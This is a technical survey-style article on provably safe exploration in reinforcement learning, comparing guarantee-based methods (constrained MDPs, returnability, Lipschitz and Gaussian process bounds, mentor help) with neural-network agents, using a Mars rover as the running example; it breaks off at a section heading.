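# Provably safe exploration compared with neural-network agents

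## Safe exploration and why it needs assumptions

Safe exploration means learning by trial and error while obeying a safety constraint throughout the learning, not only afterwards. It is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) acts, observes the result and a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. An agent that starts with no knowledge of its environment has to try actions whose results it cannot predict. A bad action can destroy a physical machine, whereas in a video game it only loses a round.

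Some researchers prove, under stated assumptions about the world, that an agent enters no forbidden state while it learns. Others train neural networks on much larger problems and measure how often they break the rules. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) write in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that methods with guarantees often struggle to scale to complex tasks, while methods that scale typically fail to keep the agent safe during learning. The two approaches differ mostly in what they assume before the agent first acts.

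### A rover on unknown terrain

A planetary rover is the field's standard example. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) based their simulated rover on the Mars Science Laboratory, which can drive 20 metres before it receives new instructions from Earth and can climb slopes of at most 30°. They divided a 120 by 70 metre patch of real Martian terrain data into one-metre squares and let the rover move up, down, left or right. The patch has a hill too steep to climb and a crater that the rover can enter but not leave. The rover does not know the heights in advance.

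The problem is usually modeled as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, and in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Here the states are the squares, the actions are the four moves, and the reward might be the scientific value of the rock on a square. A policy π is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. R(π) is the total reward that a policy collects on average, usually with later rewards counting slightly less. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the largest R(π), so if the best rocks could lie past the crater's edge, it will send the rover there to check.

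One way to discourage dangerous behaviour is to subtract a penalty for it from the reward. Ray, Achiam and Amodei object in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a designer cannot check beforehand which penalty will give the safety they want. A penalty that is too small leads to unsafe behaviour, and one that is too large can stop the agent from learning anything. Ray and colleagues favour the constrained MDP (CMDP), which adds a second signal, the cost. For example, the cost could be 1 for every step on ground that is too steep and 0 otherwise. If C(π) is the expected total cost, the task is to maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d, where the designer sets the limit d in advance.

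### What counts as safe

A limit on expected cost constrains only the average, so it can allow frequent small violations or rare severe ones. Suppose d = 1, so the rover may take one unsafe step per drive on average. A policy that crosses one steep square on every drive meets the limit. So does a policy that completes 99 drives with no unsafe steps, then slides into the crater on the hundredth and spends 100 steps there.

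A state-wise constraint rules out both policies because it requires every visited state to be safe. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) lists torque limits on a robot arm, the distance between a car and an obstacle, and pressure in a chemical plant as cases that need a constraint this strict. A single violation can destroy the equipment.

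A limit on the probability of ever entering a bad state falls between the two. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, connect it to the cost limit using the fact that the probability of at least one unsafe step is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps. So a cost limit of 0.01 caps the risk at 1%, but a limit of 1 or more gives no useful bound. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a cost function on the same idea. For a drive of T + 1 steps and a tolerated risk δ, each unsafe step has a cost of 1 − δ/(T+1) and each safe step has a cost of −δ/(T+1). The total is the number of unsafe steps minus δ, so keeping its expectation at or below zero keeps the risk at or below δ. Discounting later steps weakens this guarantee by an amount of order δT(1−γ), where γ is the discount factor. A policy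 can meet the risk limit without meeting the cost limit. The crater policy above has a 1% chance of disaster, which satisfies a 1% risk limit, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 1, a hundred times too high for the cost version.

None of this addresses the crater floor, which may be flat, so a rover there can satisfy the slope limit and still be unable to leave. Safe exploration therefore also requires returnability, the ability to get back from a state to a known safe set without leaving safe states. Much of reinforcement learning avoids this problem by assuming ergodicity, meaning some policy leads from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. Ray and colleagues reject reversibility as a definition of safety because it forbids good irreversible actions, such as drilling a core sample, along with bad ones. Their objection seems right if reversibility is the whole definition,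 but as a condition alongside the slope limit, reversibility is hard to do without. In a comparison by Turchetta and colleagues, a rover that checked only slopes soon reached a spot with no safe way to continue. Another rover checked only for a way back, using a map that showed every square as connected, and it crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move.

### During learning, and with what probability

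Each of these requirements can apply from the first step or only to the finished policy. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the field to include constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes", so a method can qualify even if it crashes many rovers during training, provided the final policy is safe. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, require C(π) ≤ d for the policy used in every training episode, and note that many CMDP algorithms meet the limit only at convergence. A CMDP defines which policies are acceptable but gives no method for exploring acceptably, so Ray and colleagues measure the average cost over the whole of training as well as the cost of the final policy.

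A safety guarantee can hold in every episode without ensuring that every state is safe. Vignola and colleagues and Wendl and colleagues both promise safety in every episode, but only as a bound on expected cost. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) promise that, with high probability, every visited state is safe at every step, which they call a substantially harder problem.

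The guarantee holds only "with high probability" because the rover's measurements are noisy, and an unlucky run of them could make a steep square look gentle. The theorems therefore allow a failure probability δ, which covers unlucky noise but not false assumptions. Whether δ applies to one step or to the whole run matters, because a rover that is safe with probability 0.999 at each of 525 steps, with independent failures, has only a 59% chance of finishing unharmed. The theorem of Turchetta and colleagues covers the whole run. In their experiment, which lasted up to 525 iterations, they used narrower confidence intervals than the theorem requires and aimed for safety per iteration, because the required intervals make the rover very cautious.

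### Two worlds that differ in one square

Without assumptions, the rover can't tell whether a square it hasn't visited is safe. Suppose two versions of Mars differ only in one unvisited square, X. In one version X is level ground with the best rock on the map, and in the other it is the edge of the crater. The rover senses only the square it stands on, so it would have to enter X to find out which version it is in.

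Until it enters X, the rover receives the same observations in both worlds, so it must behave the same way in both. Let p be the probability that it ever enters X. The rover is lost with probability p in the crater world and misses the best rock with probability 1 − p in the other. These probabilities add up to 1, so randomising cannot make both small. If the rover must be safe with probability 0.99 in both worlds, p can be at most 0.01, so when X is harmless the rover still leaves it unvisited at least 99% of the time. The same argument applies to every square whose safety the rover does not already know, including the first one it would enter. A camera alone does not solve this, because recognising danger in a picture requires prior knowledge of how pictures relate to slopes.

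Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call the simplest form of this the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. Indistinguishable worlds were used earlier in proofs about how fast any agent can learn. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) traces the technique to work by Lai and Robbins in 1985 and illustrates it with a pair of ten-state MDPs that look identical to an agent that keeps to its preferred loop. A good learner must sometimes leave the loop to rule out the other MDP, but if leaving can be fatal, the agent cannot do so safely.

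*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a more general result about agents guaranteed to become optimal eventually in every environment that a computer could simulate. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, because anything it neglects could lead to reward in some environment. If each try carries at least some fixed chance of destroying the agent, the agent is eventually destroyed. More exactly, the theorem shows that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes permanently inaccessible to the agent, so the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated. The proof assumes that no course of action yields near-maximal reward forever. The theorem applies to agents that cannot exclude any computable environment in advance. Engineers don't have to build such agents, but avoiding this outcome requires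 prior knowledge or outside help.

Plaut and colleagues sort the known ways to make exploration safe into three groups: assuming that errors are recoverable, giving the agent prior knowledge, and letting it ask for help. Asking for help also requires prior structure. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows that in general an agent either keeps asking its mentor at a constant rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. The paper's positive result requires that the mentor's policy come from a learnable class and that advice for one situation be nearly as good in a similar one.

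### What the proofs assume

The provable methods rule out the crater world with some version of the following.

- A safe seed (states, actions or a policy known to be safe before learning starts) gives the agent something permissible to do at the first step.
- Smoothness, a bound on how fast danger can change with distance, lets the agent judge a square from measurements on its neighbours.
- A well-calibrated model, whose confidence intervals contain the true function everywhere with the stated probability, turns noisy measurements into a worst case that the agent can plan around.
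- A way back, or a reset that returns the agent to the start, keeps one acceptable step from becoming a trap.
- A safety check that a computer can finish in time makes it possible to run the method as well as prove things about it.

In the rover papers of Turchetta and Murali, the agent knows where each move leads and has to learn only what is dangerous, whereas in those of Wendl and Vignola it has to learn the motion itself. The seed in these latter papers is therefore a policy. Vignola and colleagues require at least one policy that stays under the cost limit, with a margin, for every kind of motion that the prior knowledge allows. Returnability excludes regions that the agent can enter safely but not leave safely, which *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) calls "safe islands". The computational condition becomes a constraint early. Many of the proofs model the unknown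 function with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that gives a prediction and a standard deviation at every input. Murali and colleagues note that the computation needed to update it grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Wendl and colleagues found the worst case over all plausible models intractable to compute, so they replaced it with a more cautious bound.

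The smoothness assumption is usually Lipschitz continuity. A function is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if its values at any two points differ by at most L times the distance between them. Suppose a square's safety margin is 30° minus its slope, ignoring the direction of travel, and L is 3° per metre. The rover measures a margin of 12° where it stands. The margin is then at least 9° one metre away and at least 0° four metres away, so every square within four metres is safe to stand on. At five metres the margin could be −3°, so the rover may not go there yet. If the measurement could be off by 3°, the rover must assume a margin of 9°, and the safe radius shrinks to three metres. The rover drives outward, measures again and extends the safe region.

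Square X is one metre from a square with a 12° margin. A crater wall of 50° at X would mean a margin of −20°, a drop of 32° in one metre, which L = 3° per metre forbids. The assumption therefore rules out the crater, and X is safe to enter even though nobody has visited it. This guarantee is only as reliable as L, which the designer has to supply before the rover moves. Setting L too high limits how far the rover can explore. With L = 32° per metre, even level ground, which has a margin of 30°, guarantees safety for less than a metre around it, so the rover never leaves its starting squares.

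### Agents built from neural networks

A neural network is a function that alternates layers of weighted sums with simple nonlinear steps. Training adjusts the weights to fit data. A deep constrained agent is a neural-network policy trained to maximise reward while pushing its estimated expected cost below a limit. This is often done by Lagrangian training, which subtracts a penalty from the reward for each unit of cost and raises the penalty while the cost is too high. Such an agent can run without a safe seed, a value for L or a list of states. It also generalises, because all squares share the same weights and experience on some squares changes the output on every other, including squares the rover has never seen. That output is often good, but there is no bound on how wrong it can be on a particular unvisited square.

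One could try to derive the number from smoothness. If the network predicts safety margins, its error at a new square is at most its error at a measured square plus the distance between them times the sum of the terrain's and the network's Lipschitz constants. The terrain's constant must still be assumed. The network's constant is determined by its weights, but Virmaux and Scaman proved in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) that computing it exactly is NP-hard even with two layers, so no efficient method exists for all cases unless P = NP. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), with three layers it is NP-hard even to approximate the constant within any fixed factor. These are worst-case results, and a valid upper bound takes little computation, since it can be found by multiplying the norms of the layers. The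 bound may be loose, though, in which case the rover is in the same position as with L = 32.

Statistical learning theory offers another kind of bound, on a network's average error over new data from the same source as its training data. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) reports that most such bounds for deep networks are vacuous, impossible to compute, or valid only for restricted types of model. It derives usable bounds by comparing the network with a simpler model that has a tight guarantee, and tests them on image and text classifiers up to GPT-2. Even a tight bound on average error allows a network that misjudges 1% of squares to make all its mistakes along the crater's rim. The bound also covers only data from the same source, and a rover that explores is designed to head for squares unlike the ones that supplied its data.

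## Ergodicity and the ability to return

Classical exploration algorithms direct a rover toward unfamiliar squares. The standard example is R-MAX, by Brafman and Tennenholtz. The agent keeps a running model of its MDP. It attaches a bonus, equal to the largest reward in the MDP, to every action it has not yet tried often enough in a given state, and then plans as if the bonuses were real. Each plan leads either to high reward or to something the agent has not tried, and after enough tries the bonus disappears. The proof that this works efficiently depends on the agent being able to reach the remaining bonuses from wherever it is.

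Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, define ergodicity for an agent's belief, which is a probability distribution over the MDPs it might be in. The belief is ergodic if, for every pair of states s and s′, some policy leads from s to s′ with probability 1. They complain that researchers present this assumption as a harmless technicality, although it rarely holds in interesting problems. In their first test, every square of a grid has a height from 1 to 5, and the agent can drop any distance but climb only one level at a time. Before seeing the whole map, an agent with an R-MAX-style bonus dropped to a spot it could not climb out of. The bonuses elsewhere were still high, but no policy could reach them from there.

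### Policies that leave a way home

Moldovan and Abbeel restrict the agent to exploration policies that keep a way home open. They imagine an operator who may end the experiment at any moment, perhaps because a helicopter is low on fuel. The agent leaves its home state s₀ under an outbound policy π_o. At the recall time T it stops, in whatever state S_T it has reached, and switches to a return policy π_r. The outbound policy is δ-safe if there is a single return policy for which

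E[ probability that π_r reaches s₀ from S_T ] ≥ δ,

where the expectation runs over the belief, the outbound path and the recall time. Here δ is the chance of getting home, so a higher δ is safer, whereas most later papers use the letter for the chance of failure. The recall comes at each step with probability 1 − γ, so with γ = 0.999 the agent is out for about 1,000 steps on average. In an ergodic MDP every policy is δ-safe at every level and the constraint excludes nothing.

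Moldovan and Abbeel give counter-examples to three simpler definitions of safety. One of these definitions lists safe states and actions and forbids the rest. In their counter-example, two policies begin with the same action and pass through the same state, yet one is safe at level 0.8 and the other is certain to end in a sink. Safety also depends on how often the agent repeats an action. A ledge with a 1% chance of collapsing at each crossing is safe at level 0.99 for one crossing but almost certain to collapse over a thousand. The objection to listing safe states and actions doesn't apply when every move has a fixed, known result, as in the rover model of Turchetta and colleagues, whose method uses an operation on sets of states to look for a way back.

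The definition requires one return policy for all the possible worlds together, which is stricter than requiring only that a way back exist in each. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds, and the way back from state B runs through U in one and through L in the other. A way back exists in both worlds, but an agent at B does not know which one to take.

The last shortcut is to average the possible worlds into a single model and check safety in that model. For example, a gate on the way home might be either always open or always shut, with probability 0.5 each. In the averaged model, the gate opens with probability 0.5 on each attempt, so an agent that keeps trying eventually gets through with probability 1. The true probability is 0.5, however long the agent tries.

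### A condition that a computer can check

Deciding whether δ-safe policies exist is NP-hard in general. Moldovan and Abbeel prove this with 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause has three entries and needs at least one of them to be true. They build an MDP in which the route from a state S to the home state D passes through one entry of every clause, and the agent can leave an entry only if it is true. A route is therefore open only if the assignment satisfies every clause. The belief gives every assignment the same probability. A trivial policy moves the agent from D to S and waits there. If some assignment of the k variables satisfies every clause, the agent's chance of being able to return home is at least 2⁻ᵏ. Otherwise it is zero, so checking even this policy amounts to solving 3SAT.

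The construction works because one variable controls many states at once. A rover also relies on this kind of correlation to learn about a square before entering it, so a safe explorer can't assume that states are independent.

Moldovan and Abbeel instead enforce a stricter condition that is easy to compute. They go back to the averaged model and subtract a penalty for uncertainty. Let P(s′) be the unknown true probability that action a in state s leads to s′, and p(s′) its average under the belief. The correction is

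σ(s,a) = Σ_s′ E[ min(0, P(s′) − p(s′)) ],

which is never positive. The exact correction would weight each difference P(s′) − p(s′) by the chance of getting home from s′ in that particular world. Nobody knows those chances, but they lie between 0 and 1, so counting only the negative differences, at full weight, covers the worst case. With σ added at every step, the averaged model gives a lower bound on the true chance of return.

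For the gate, σ is −0.5 per attempt. In the averaged model, the agent needs two attempts on average, so the lower bound on its chance of getting through is 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. The true chance is 0.5, so the bound is valid but too cautious. Halving σ would give exactly 0.5, which fits Moldovan and Abbeel's remark that the correction in their grid worlds was about twice as large as necessary. Once the agent has seen whether the gate is open, the correction is zero.

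The return policy enters the problem only through the chance of getting home from each state, so two linear programs solved in turn are enough. The first finds the best return policy. It pays 1 for reaching home, adds σ at every step before that, and gives for each state s a lower bound v(s) on the chance of return. The second finds the outbound policy that collects the most reward and exploration bonus subject to

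E[ Σ_t γᵗ ( (1 − γ) v(S_t) + γ σ(S_t, A_t) ) ] ≥ δ.

This is a constrained MDP whose constraint signal is the chance of return. Its solutions are usually randomised, which made the agent wander in practice, so Moldovan and Abbeel have it take the safest of the actions the solution proposes. After each step the agent updates its belief and solves both programs again. In the published pseudocode, the agent's current state becomes the new home in each round, so δ applies to each plan and does not cap the risk of the whole mission.

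### The Mars experiment

For a larger test, Moldovan and Abbeel simulated a rover on an area of Mars 2 km by 1 km. They divided it into a grid of 100 by 50 squares, each 20 metres across, and ran each explorer for 15,000 steps. The rover can descend slopes of up to 45° but climb only up to 5°, so many descents are irreversible. It starts with height data from an orbiting camera and measures nearby heights more precisely as it drives. They measured success by how much the rover reduced the entropy of the height map, which is its uncertainty about the terrain.

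| Explorer | Entropy reduction | Planning time per step (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, δ = 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.86 ± 1.47 |
| Safe, δ = 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.94 ± 7.14 |
| Safe, δ = 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.57 ± 3.19 |
| Averaged model without σ, δ = 0.98 | as poor as unsafe | 2.55 ± 0.42 |
| Unsafe | 3,214 | 1.62 ± 0.26 |

The most cautious of these safe explorers learned more than twice as much as the unsafe one, and the least cautious learned about eleven times as much. The unsafe rover soon drove into a crater and spent the rest of its 15,000 steps there. Requiring the rover to be able to return keeps the rest of the map within reach, and on terrain like this that benefit outweighs the detours. Among the safe explorers, though, more caution meant less exploration, and at level 1.0 safe exploration was impossible. The explorer that checked safety in the averaged model without the correction did as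 badly as the unsafe one, so the gate problem also arises in practice.

The Mars figures come from a single map and have no error bars. The constraint also raised the share of squares explored in random grid worlds, which were tested with between 20 and 1,000 maps for each size. The agent replans at every step, so at 5.86 seconds a step, 15,000 steps take about 24 hours of computation for a world of only 5,000 squares.

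The guarantee holds under the agent's belief, so if that belief assigns too little probability to the real terrain, a computed 98% chance of return may be far from the true one. The agent also needs a good deal of prior knowledge. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* points out that it must know in advance a function that turns the observable attributes of states, such as their heights, into transition probabilities.

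### Learning from similar states

The *Analogies* paper drops that requirement. Its algorithm, Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE), learns random dynamics from scratch and learns about a dangerous action by practising a similar, harmless one. The paper's example is a tightrope walker who trains on a rope a few feet off the ground. The designer supplies a function that matches each outcome on one rope with the corresponding outcome on the other, and a distance Δ that bounds the total difference between the two sets of probabilities. Δ is 0 if the ropes behave identically.

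ASE needs finitely many states and actions and a known reward function in which negative rewards mark danger. Beyond that, it makes five assumptions.

- The agent starts in a known safe set Z₀ of state-action pairs, within which it can travel from any state to any other.
- Let Z_safe contain every pair from which some policy returns to Z₀ with probability 1 and without danger. Within Z_safe, too, the agent can travel from any state to any other.
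- Travel does not take too long. Within any such connected set, some policy reaches a chosen state with probability at least 1/2 in a number of steps that is polynomial in the number of states and actions.
- Every transition has probability 0 or at least τ, and the agent knows τ.
- From any action in Z_safe at the edge of the current safe set, there is a return path on which every unfamiliar step resembles some step inside the current set, with Δ at most τ/4.

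ASE therefore still assumes ergodicity, but only inside Z_safe. The fourth assumption is needed because the agent is not allowed to take an action until it knows every state the action could lead to, and no finite number of trials would rule out arbitrarily rare outcomes. The fifth is the hardest for the designer to meet, since every dangerous action on the way back must have a similar one that the agent can practice safely.

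In return, with high probability ASE never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs, and it falls noticeably short of the best safe policy on only a polynomial number of steps. In a test on a grid of five islands surrounded by danger, R-MAX entered an average of 5,016 unsafe states. A learner that mostly takes the best known action and sometimes a random one entered 915, and MBIE, which explores only where reward seems possible, entered 85. ASE entered no unsafe states in this test or in a small platform game.

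### Resets, supplied and learned

If an engineer can reset the agent to the start after every attempt, the agent does not need to be able to return there on its own. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy et al., 2021) relies on such resets. It assumes finitely many states and actions, episodes of H steps that all begin in the same state, costs between 0 and 1 per step, and a known limit C̄ on the expected total cost of an episode. The agent also knows a baseline policy and its expected cost C̄_b, which is strictly below the limit.

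The agent runs the baseline for the first K₀ episodes to collect data, then plans a new policy for each episode. It adds a margin to its cost estimates to account for their uncertainty, and gives a bonus to actions it has rarely tried so that it keeps exploring. It also assumes the most favourable transition probabilities that the data allow, and the margin is large enough to cover any error this introduces. With probability at least 1 − 5δ, where δ is now a failure probability, the policy in every episode satisfies the limit.

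K₀ grows in proportion to S²AH⁴/(C̄ − C̄_b)², where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. The main paper has two test problems, one with three states in a circle and the other a media buffer with 21 states, since it holds from 0 to 20 packets. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the formula gives about 4,000 baseline episodes for the first and about 550,000 for the second. Bura and colleagues name the restriction to small tables of states as the limitation of their work. DOPE never exceeded the cost limit in either problem, while an earlier algorithm without the added caution exceeded it substantially. Like any limit on average cost, this one can allow the rover to enter the crater, but the next reset lifts it out. Wendl and colleagues and Vignola and colleagues also work in episodes.

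Manual resets take a lot of human effort. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) have the agent learn to reset itself. They train two neural-network policies at once, a forward policy that attempts the task and a reset policy that tries to return to the start. The agent also learns to estimate the value of each action under the reset policy. If the reset reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, this value is the probability of getting back. Before the forward policy acts, the agent checks the estimate, and if it is below a threshold, the reset policy takes over. This is Moldovan and Abbeel's chance of return, except that a network estimates it from experience and nothing guarantees that the estimate is a lower bound. To allow for error, they train an ensemble of networks, and in the most cautious version the agent turns back if any one of them estimates a value below the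 threshold.

They formally assume only that some policy can reset from at least one reachable state of maximum reward. This ensures that the task can be solved without manual resets, but it does not keep the agent out of traps while it learns. An untrained reset policy cannot identify irreversible states, and a person must reset the agent when the policy fails repeatedly. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut these manual resets by 78%. Compared with ordinary training, a simulated arm learned to push a puck with half as many manual resets, and a simulated cheetah near a cliff learned its task with about a tenth as many.

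Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) show in *REVERSAL-BENCH* that, without intervention, a small risk per step compounds until the agent is almost certainly trapped. Their benchmark varies how much of the environment is irreversible. When a robot arm trained without resets had to move objects progressively closer to the edge of a table, the share of test runs that ended with the object out of reach rose from 0.10 to 0.95. With resets, it stayed at zero. In a simpler navigation task, the Leave no Trace agent was trapped in nearly every run at the highest level of irreversibility, and agents trained under a cost limit were trapped more often as irreversibility increased.

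Shaik and Venkataraman also tested versions of the environments with the same obstacles but a way out, and no agent ended up trapped. They take this as proof that irreversibility causes the failure, but it is weaker evidence than they suggest, because an agent cannot be permanently trapped where there is a way out. One method that plans with a learned world model found a way to cross the navigation trap at high speed, though it had fallen in while exploring.

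### Traps, and asking for help

Without resets or prior knowledge, trying to learn everything is fatal to an agent, even by a lenient standard of success. Cohen and colleagues call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, its expected future reward approaches the best available from its current position. The weak version requires this only on average over time. The standard is lenient because an agent stuck at the bottom of a crater can meet it by doing as well as possible there.

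Agents that must become optimal in every computable environment are doomed because they can never stop trying things. Suppose an agent tries some manoeuvre n times in a situation that keeps recurring, then stops. There is a computable environment that matches the real one so far but gives maximal reward forever after try n + 1. The agent cannot tell the two apart and has to become optimal in both, so it must try once more, and the same argument then applies to try n + 2. An agent that maximises expected reward under its prior beliefs can avoid this because it may eventually decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk, but it then loses the guarantee of becoming optimal.

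Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves all exploration to a mentor. It hands over control with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn from watching. They assume that the true environment is computable, that the mentor's policy is among the candidates Mentee considers, and that Mentee discounts the distant future. They also assume that its prior over environments and mentor policies has finite entropy, so there is only a finite amount to learn. Under these assumptions, the rate at which Mentee hands over control goes to zero, and its expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's. However, only the exploration is safe, because Mentee can still generalise badly and destroy itself when it acts on its own.

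In a 10 by 10 grid where each cell was a trap with probability 0.2, the mentor avoided the traps, whose locations it knew, and otherwise moved at random. The agent Mentee called on the mentor in about 7% of steps and collected more reward than the mentor or any of three asymptotically optimal agents.

Plaut and colleagues object to measuring success from the agent's current position, since an agent that has walked into Hell then counts as successful. They compare the agent with its mentor from the same starting state, over a single run of T steps with no resets and possibly infinitely many states. Their proof goes through a simpler problem in which the only goal is to avoid catastrophe, and it relies on these conditions:

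- The mentor follows a fixed policy, which belongs to a class that the agent knows. The class must be learnable in a technical sense (finite Littlestone dimension, or finite VC dimension if the states do not concentrate too heavily in one place).
- Advice carries over between similar states. Using the mentor's action for state s′ in state s changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between s and s′.
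- The agent can measure how far the current state is from those where it has asked before. It does not have to know L.

An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action. The agent looks for the nearest state in which it asked for help and the mentor chose the same action. If that state is within a distance ε, the agent takes the action, and otherwise it asks for help. The learning algorithm keeps the number of wrong actions small, and the distance rule limits the damage of each one to Lε. When ε shrinks at the right rate as T grows, the total added risk of catastrophe goes to zero. The agent never sees a reward, so its behaviour doesn't depend on what counts as a catastrophe, and the bound covers every definition that satisfies the second condition. Plaut and colleagues use this to show that the agent's total shortfall in reward against the mentor and its number of questions both grow more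 slowly than T.

In their earlier paper, Plaut and colleagues show why the class must be learnable. They divide the line from 0 to 1 into many short sections, and the correct action in each section is unrelated to those in its neighbours. An agent that rarely asks for advice gets none about most sections and has to guess there. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but over a long run the risks add up to near-certain catastrophe, even with a mentor who never errs.

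The agent's safety is guaranteed only relative to the mentor's, so a mentor who drives the rover into craters doesn't make it safe. The agent may also need to ask many more questions when it takes many numbers to describe a state. With n numbers per state, the bound on questions in the catastrophe problem grows as T to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2), where T is the number of steps. Leaving out constants, the bound for a run of a million steps is about 32,000 questions if n is 1 and over 500,000 if n is 10. Moldovan and Abbeel put the communication delay between Earth and Mars at 16.6 minutes, so a rover that asked 32,000 questions would spend about a year waiting.

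## Expanding a known safe set with Gaussian processes

If a rover's safety margin at one square is known to within 3°, a safe radius can be found by subtraction. Many provable methods use Gaussian process (GP) regression to combine a few hundred noisy measurements from scattered squares into a worst case for every other square. These methods start from a safe seed and add a state once its worst case is acceptable.

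Let x be an option that a list of numbers can describe, such as a square on a map, and let g(x) be its unknown safety margin. The option is safe if g(x) ≥ 0.

### Prediction and uncertainty

A GP needs a kernel k(x, x′), which encodes how closely the designer expects g(x) and g(x′) to agree. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel, exp(−s²/2ℓ²), where s is the distance between x and x′ and ℓ is a length scale. This kernel equals 1 when s = 0 and is close to 0 when s is greater than 3ℓ.

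Suppose the agent has taken t measurements, with results y = (y₁, …, y_t). The GP then gives every point x a predicted value μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x):

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k(x)

Here k(x) lists the kernel values between x and each measured point, K is the table of kernel values among the measured points, I is the identity matrix, and λ allows for noise. The prediction is a weighted sum of the measurements. The standard deviation depends on where the agent measured but not on the measured values. With a single, almost noiseless measurement y₁, the formulas reduce to μ = k·y₁ and σ² = 1 − k², where k is the kernel value between x and the measured point. σ is 0.10 at a tenth of a length scale from the measured point, 0.80 at one length scale, and at three almost 1, its value with no measurement.

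### How wide the interval has to be

The terrain g is one fixed function, not a random draw from the GP, so σ(x) is not an ordinary standard deviation, and the proofs instead assume a limit on g's norm in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). As Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) explain in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, this space contains functions built as weighted sums of copies of the kernel, centred at different points, and the norm measures how large the weights have to be. With the squared exponential kernel, a function that is +1 at one point and −1 at another has a norm of at least 1.4 if the points are far apart, and at least 20 if they are a tenth of a length scale apart. A cliff therefore has a large norm, so assuming a norm of at most B rules out cliffs above a certain steepness. The designer has to know B in advance, and the guarantee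 no longer holds if the true norm is larger.

Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, proved how far the prediction can then be from the truth. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|g(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β σ(x), where β = B + R √(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

β is the confidence multiplier. R bounds the measurement noise, which may be any zero-mean error between −R and R, or Gaussian with standard deviation R. The theorem sets λ slightly above 1, whatever the noise.

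The first part of β covers the error that the GP makes even without noise, because it pulls its predictions towards zero where it has little data. This error is at most B σ(x). The second part covers the noise that enters through the weighted sum. The inequality holds at all points and all times at once. Safe exploration needs this because the agent uses earlier noisy results to choose where to measure next, so a bound for points chosen beforehand would not apply.

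The remaining quantity, γ, is the information gain. It is the most that t measurements can reveal about the function, and for a GP it equals

γ = max ½ ln det(I + K/λ),

where the maximum runs over all ways of placing the t measurements. (The letter is the same as for the discount factor, but the two have nothing to do with each other.) Take 100 measurements and λ = 1. If every point had the same value, one number would describe the function and γ would be ½ ln 101, or about 2.3. If no point carried any information about another, γ would be 50 ln 2, or about 35. Real kernels fall in between, and γ is larger for rougher functions and for inputs with more dimensions.

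With R = 0.5, δ = 0.05 and γ = 14, the square root is 6, so the multiplier is 4 if B = 1 and 5 if B = 2. The first safe exploration papers used an older formula, √(2B + 300γ ln³(t/δ)), where B bounds the squared norm. With the same γ and δ, it gives about 1,360 after 100 measurements. The older analysis treats noise differently, but in this example this difference can shrink σ(x) by at most a factor of two.

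### A certified radius by hand

The lower bound on the safety margin g(x) is μ(x) − β σ(x), where μ(x) is the predicted margin and σ(x) is its standard deviation. If g has Lipschitz constant L, every state within a distance of (μ(x) − β σ(x))/L of x is safe too. For example, if L = 1, the predicted margin at x is 0.9 and its standard deviation is 0.2, then every state within a distance of 0.9 − 0.2β is safe.

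| Multiplier β | Lower bound on the margin | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1 | none |

With a multiplier of 5, the data are not enough to certify even the state itself as safe. Every row uses the same measurements, and in the calculation above, raising B from 1 to 2 increased the multiplier from 4 to 5.

More data can make up for a large multiplier, but slowly. Certifying a radius of 0.5 with β = 5 and the same prediction requires a standard deviation of 0.08 instead of 0.2. When λ is close to 1, the standard deviation at a spot measured n times is about 1/√(n + 1), so the agent would need about 155 measurements instead of 24, and more if γ grew while it took them.

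### SafeOpt, where the agent can jump anywhere

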